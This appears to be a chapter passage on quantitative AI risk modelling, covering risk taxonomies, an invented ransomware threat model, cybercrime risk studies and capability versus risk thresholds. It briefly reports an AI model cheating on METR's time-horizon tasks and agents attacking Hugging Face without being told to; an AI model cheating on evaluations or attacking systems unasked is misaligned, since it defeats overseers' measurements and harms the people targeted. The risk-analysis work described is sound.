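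A shared list of risks doesn't establish how likely or severe each one is. Slattery and colleagues recorded each risk as its source presented it, without judging whether the source was right. About 8 per cent of the entries in the 2025 version concern exposure to toxic content, and about 1 per cent concern competition between developers or states. These percentages reflect what people who write classifications tend to write about, so they can't be used to compare how dangerous the risks are. Many entries also overlap. The MIT AI Risk Initiative keeps experts' judgements of severity and reports of actual incidents in separate datasets.

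The list is still useful for checking that no risk has been forgotten. None of the 65 classifications covered all 24 subdomains, and the average one covered eight. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning that such lists can seem more complete than they are.

### From an entry to a threat model

People can measure a vague danger like "cyberattacks" once they write a threat model, which lays out the steps from a source of danger to a specific harm. Suppose the actors are criminal gangs that attack large companies with ransomware, and the capability that worries us is an AI system's skill at finding weaknesses in software. The figures in this example are invented.

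An attack has four steps. The gang has a 20 per cent chance of getting into the company's network. If it does, it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the important machines, then a 40 per cent chance of disabling the backups, then a 50 per cent chance of locking the files before anyone notices. Multiplying these gives a 2 per cent chance that the whole attack succeeds. If gangs make 10 attempts a year and each success does $500 million of damage, the expected damage is

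10 × 0.02 × $500 million = $100 million a year.

Now suppose AI lets the gangs make 30 attempts a year and doubles their chance of getting into the network, from 20 to 40 per cent. The chance of success rises to 4 per cent, and the expected damage becomes

30 × 0.04 × $500 million = $600 million a year.

AI helped with only one of the four steps, but it doubled the success rate because every attack requires that step. Defenders can likewise reduce the damage by changing one step. If companies protected their backups so well that gangs could disable them only 20 per cent of the time, the expected damage would fall to $300 million, even if nobody did anything about AI.

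The last part of the model is the developer's safeguards. If they reduce gangs' chance of getting the AI's help to 25 per cent, the expected damage is a quarter of $600 million plus three quarters of $100 million, or $225 million.

As with the dam, the average doesn't show how the damage is spread over time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack in a given year is about 18 per cent without AI and about 71 per cent with AI and no safeguards.

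| Input | What people can measure | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Attacks that victims detect and report | Attacks that nobody reported, and how many more AI would encourage |
| Chance that each step succeeds | How often testers succeed with and without AI in a controlled trial | Whether criminals would do as well against a real company |
| Damage per attack | Ransoms, repairs and lost business in past cases | The cost of an attack worse than any so far |
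| Safeguards | How often testers get round them | How hard determined criminals would try |

Even the middle column has gaps. Attackers publicize only their successes, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, so failed attempts are especially hard to count. Controlled trials are expensive and can test only existing AI systems, and nobody can run a realistic one with a hostile state's best hackers.

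### Nine models of cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of this kind, built with real data where it was available. The scenarios range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to states stealing secrets. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success, and the damage per successful attack. The steps of an attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides what hackers do into 14 tactics.

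The researchers first estimated the damage without AI, using police, government and industry data. They then chose two benchmarks to link an AI system's test scores to what criminals could do with it. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses 40 real software weaknesses from programmes that pay people to find them. For each of several tasks, estimators said how the factors in the damage estimate would change if criminals had an AI system able to solve it, and gave a range around each answer. A computer then drew values from these ranges repeatedly to produce a distribution of total damage.

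The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. One scenario could require 50 estimates from each expert, so the nine worked on only one, ransomware attacks against small companies. They gave estimates, discussed them in an online workshop, and revised them. For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates by simulating five invented experts.

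The language model also made estimates for the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. The experts' estimate of the total increase in damage was larger, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Such gaps arise easily because the total comes from multiplying the estimates together. If one person's estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each 70 per cent lower than another's, the total will be 97 per cent lower, even if the two agree on every probability.

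The experts' range was also very wide. Damage was below the average in more than three quarters of the outcomes simulated from their answers, because a few enormous outcomes pulled the average up. One expert estimated that, with AI, a factor would be a third of its no-AI baseline, apparently without having noticed the baseline.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected damage fell. The language model's explanation was that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found another cause: the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Suppose an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 5 per cent chance of costing $100 million. The average cost is about $6 million, but an estimator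 who forgets the rare case will put it at $1 million. The estimate of expected damage can therefore fall even when nobody has given a reason to expect less damage.

The largest increase with the AI of late 2025 was in the scenario about amateurs and fraudulent emails. This is plausible, since chatbots write convincing emails, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the test scores provide little evidence for it.

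To see which factor mattered most, Murray and colleagues compared the logarithms of the increases, so that the factors' shares add up to 100 per cent. In the invented example, attempts tripled and success doubled, so attempts account for ln 3 / ln 6, or 61 per cent, of the increase and success for the other 39 per cent. Across the nine real models, no factor was consistently the most important.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that experts could see precisely where they disagree. Two of their assumptions probably make the risk look too high, since the models give criminals unrestricted access to the AI and leave out most of what defenders might do in response. But the models also can't include kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. The Hugging Face break-in would not have fitted any of the nine scenarios, because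 they all start with a number of human attackers, and nobody had told the agents to attack the company.

### Other methods

A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), aims to extend the approach to biological and other weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Most of its examples still come from cybercrime, which is easier to quantify.

The European Union's code of practice requires developers to model serious risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't say what those are. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with 22 experts and report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the field has not agreed on which methods qualify. They compare the scenario method with a proposal to set risk thresholds using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. (Murray and colleagues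 also use such networks in their calculations.) The network makes it easy to revise an estimate after a new test result or incident, but experts still have to supply a probability for every link, which they find difficult.

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors for broad bands of risk instead of exact probabilities, and require them to write down their assumptions. Readers are less likely to mistake a band for a measurement, but bands are less useful for comparing two safeguards, because a safeguard could cut the risk by a third and leave it in the same band.

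Jackson and colleagues doubt that developers can simply borrow the methods used for nuclear plants, because nobody can list most of a general-purpose system's possible failures in advance, and some may happen without anyone noticing.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

AI companies mostly avoid these calculations by using capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger safeguards under their if-then commitments. A risk threshold limits the harm instead. Ziosi and colleagues give examples of such limits from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's annual risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

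The example of the invented ransomware gangs shows how the two kinds of threshold can lead to different conclusions. With the same AI system, the expected damage was $600 million without safeguards, $225 million with them, and $300 million if companies protected their backups but the developer did nothing. A test of the system's hacking skill would give the same result in all three cases. Ziosi and colleagues make this criticism of capability thresholds, which often leave out who the attackers are and how well their targets can defend themselves.

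An advantage of capability thresholds is that developers can test for them directly. By contrast, if a regulator capped the extra damage from a new model at $200 million a year, whether a developer met the cap could depend on whether human experts or a language model supplied the estimates. A sensible compromise is to use a risk model to decide which abilities matter and how much of each is too much, then test for those. Ziosi and colleagues cite several recent proposals along these lines.

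A capability threshold can also be loosely worded, as in the promise to add safeguards once a model can "meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon". A novice might be a biology graduate or somebody who has never worked in a laboratory. "Make" might mean writing a correct plan or producing something that works. "Meaningfully" is the hardest word to define. If 5 out of 100 novices succeed at a harmless substitute task without AI and 10 out of 100 succeed with it, a critic can call the help meaningful because the success rate doubled, while the developer can dispute that because 90 per cent still failed.

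Measuring whether a model "helps" also requires a comparison, and developers choose different ones. Some compare a new model with what people can do unaided, some with their own previous model, and some with a competitor's. If each release adds 10 per cent to the risk from the one before, ten releases multiply the risk by 2.6, yet every developer can truthfully say its model made little difference. Ziosi and colleagues worry that risk could build up across the industry this way unnoticed. A fixed baseline, such as the world before chatbots, would prevent this, but it gets harder to reconstruct every year.

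### Eleven hours or 270

Even a well-defined measurement can look more precise than it is. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. It did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

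The shortest of these is about a day and a half of work, and the longest nearly seven weeks. A newspaper that printed only "11.3 hours" would have quoted METR correctly, but its readers would probably have assumed the figure was accurate to within a few minutes. If a law applied to models with a horizon above 40 hours, whether it covered this model would depend on how cheating was scored.

More tests would not remove this difficulty, because people first have to decide what they want to know. A manager who wants to give a model a week's work should count cheating as failure, since the work wouldn't be done. Someone worried about loss of control might care more about the cheating than about the horizon, because a model that gets around the rules has shown an ability that could matter elsewhere. METR was right to publish all three figures, since readers could see how much the result depended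 on the choice of scoring.

### Harms that are easy to count

Researchers start with harms for which they have data. Murray and colleagues express all damage in dollars for simplicity, while acknowledging that cyberattacks can also injure or kill people. On that measure, an attack that costs a shop chain $50 million is ten times as bad as one that costs a hospital $5 million, even if patients die at the hospital. Jackson and colleagues leave job losses and biased algorithms out of their review. Each choice is reasonable for a single paper, but if officials set priorities using whatever models exist, some harms could get less attention just because nobody has modelled them.

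Counts of past incidents have a similar bias. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they contain the cases that attracted publicity, which may not be the most common or the most serious. An obvious chatbot blunder is more likely to make the news than a hiring program that rejects good applicants for years without anyone noticing.

Some harms are hard to model for more fundamental reasons. Researchers can measure discrimination by counting how often a program wrongly rejects people from different groups, but they can't determine from those counts how much unfairness a society should accept in return for faster decisions. They lack historical data on loss of control. Competition between developers is hard to divide into steps because each company reacts to what it expects the others to do. A single risk may also arise from many scenarios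 that affect one another, which makes it unclear what one figure for that risk would mean.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 29-author paper, describes gaps in the field without claiming to solve them. There is no agreed way to combine laboratory tests, records of how people use a model, incident reports and controlled trials into one estimate. Many safeguards are too new for anyone to know how often they fail. Outside assessors need deeper access to models than developers usually give them, but that access could help someone steal or misuse a model. Other gaps have less to do with science. For example, most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, though they could start without a better theory.

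When probabilities are too uncertain to use, planners can test each option against many different futures and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them. This is called robust decision making, and it is already used in planning for climate change and natural disasters. Ziosi and colleagues consider such methods largely untested for advanced AI. The methods also depend on someone having imagined the right futures, so they can still miss a danger nobody has thought of.

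People can sometimes measure part of a danger even when they can't put a probability on the whole. To track the gradual handover of decisions to AI, for example, a hospital could record how often its doctors overrule an AI system's advice. If the rate fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the advice might have improved, or the doctors might have stopped checking it. To find out which, the hospital could include some deliberately wrong advice in a training exercise and count how many doctors catch it. The result would show whether doctors at that hospital could still correct the system they relied on, though it wouldn't give anyone a p(doom).
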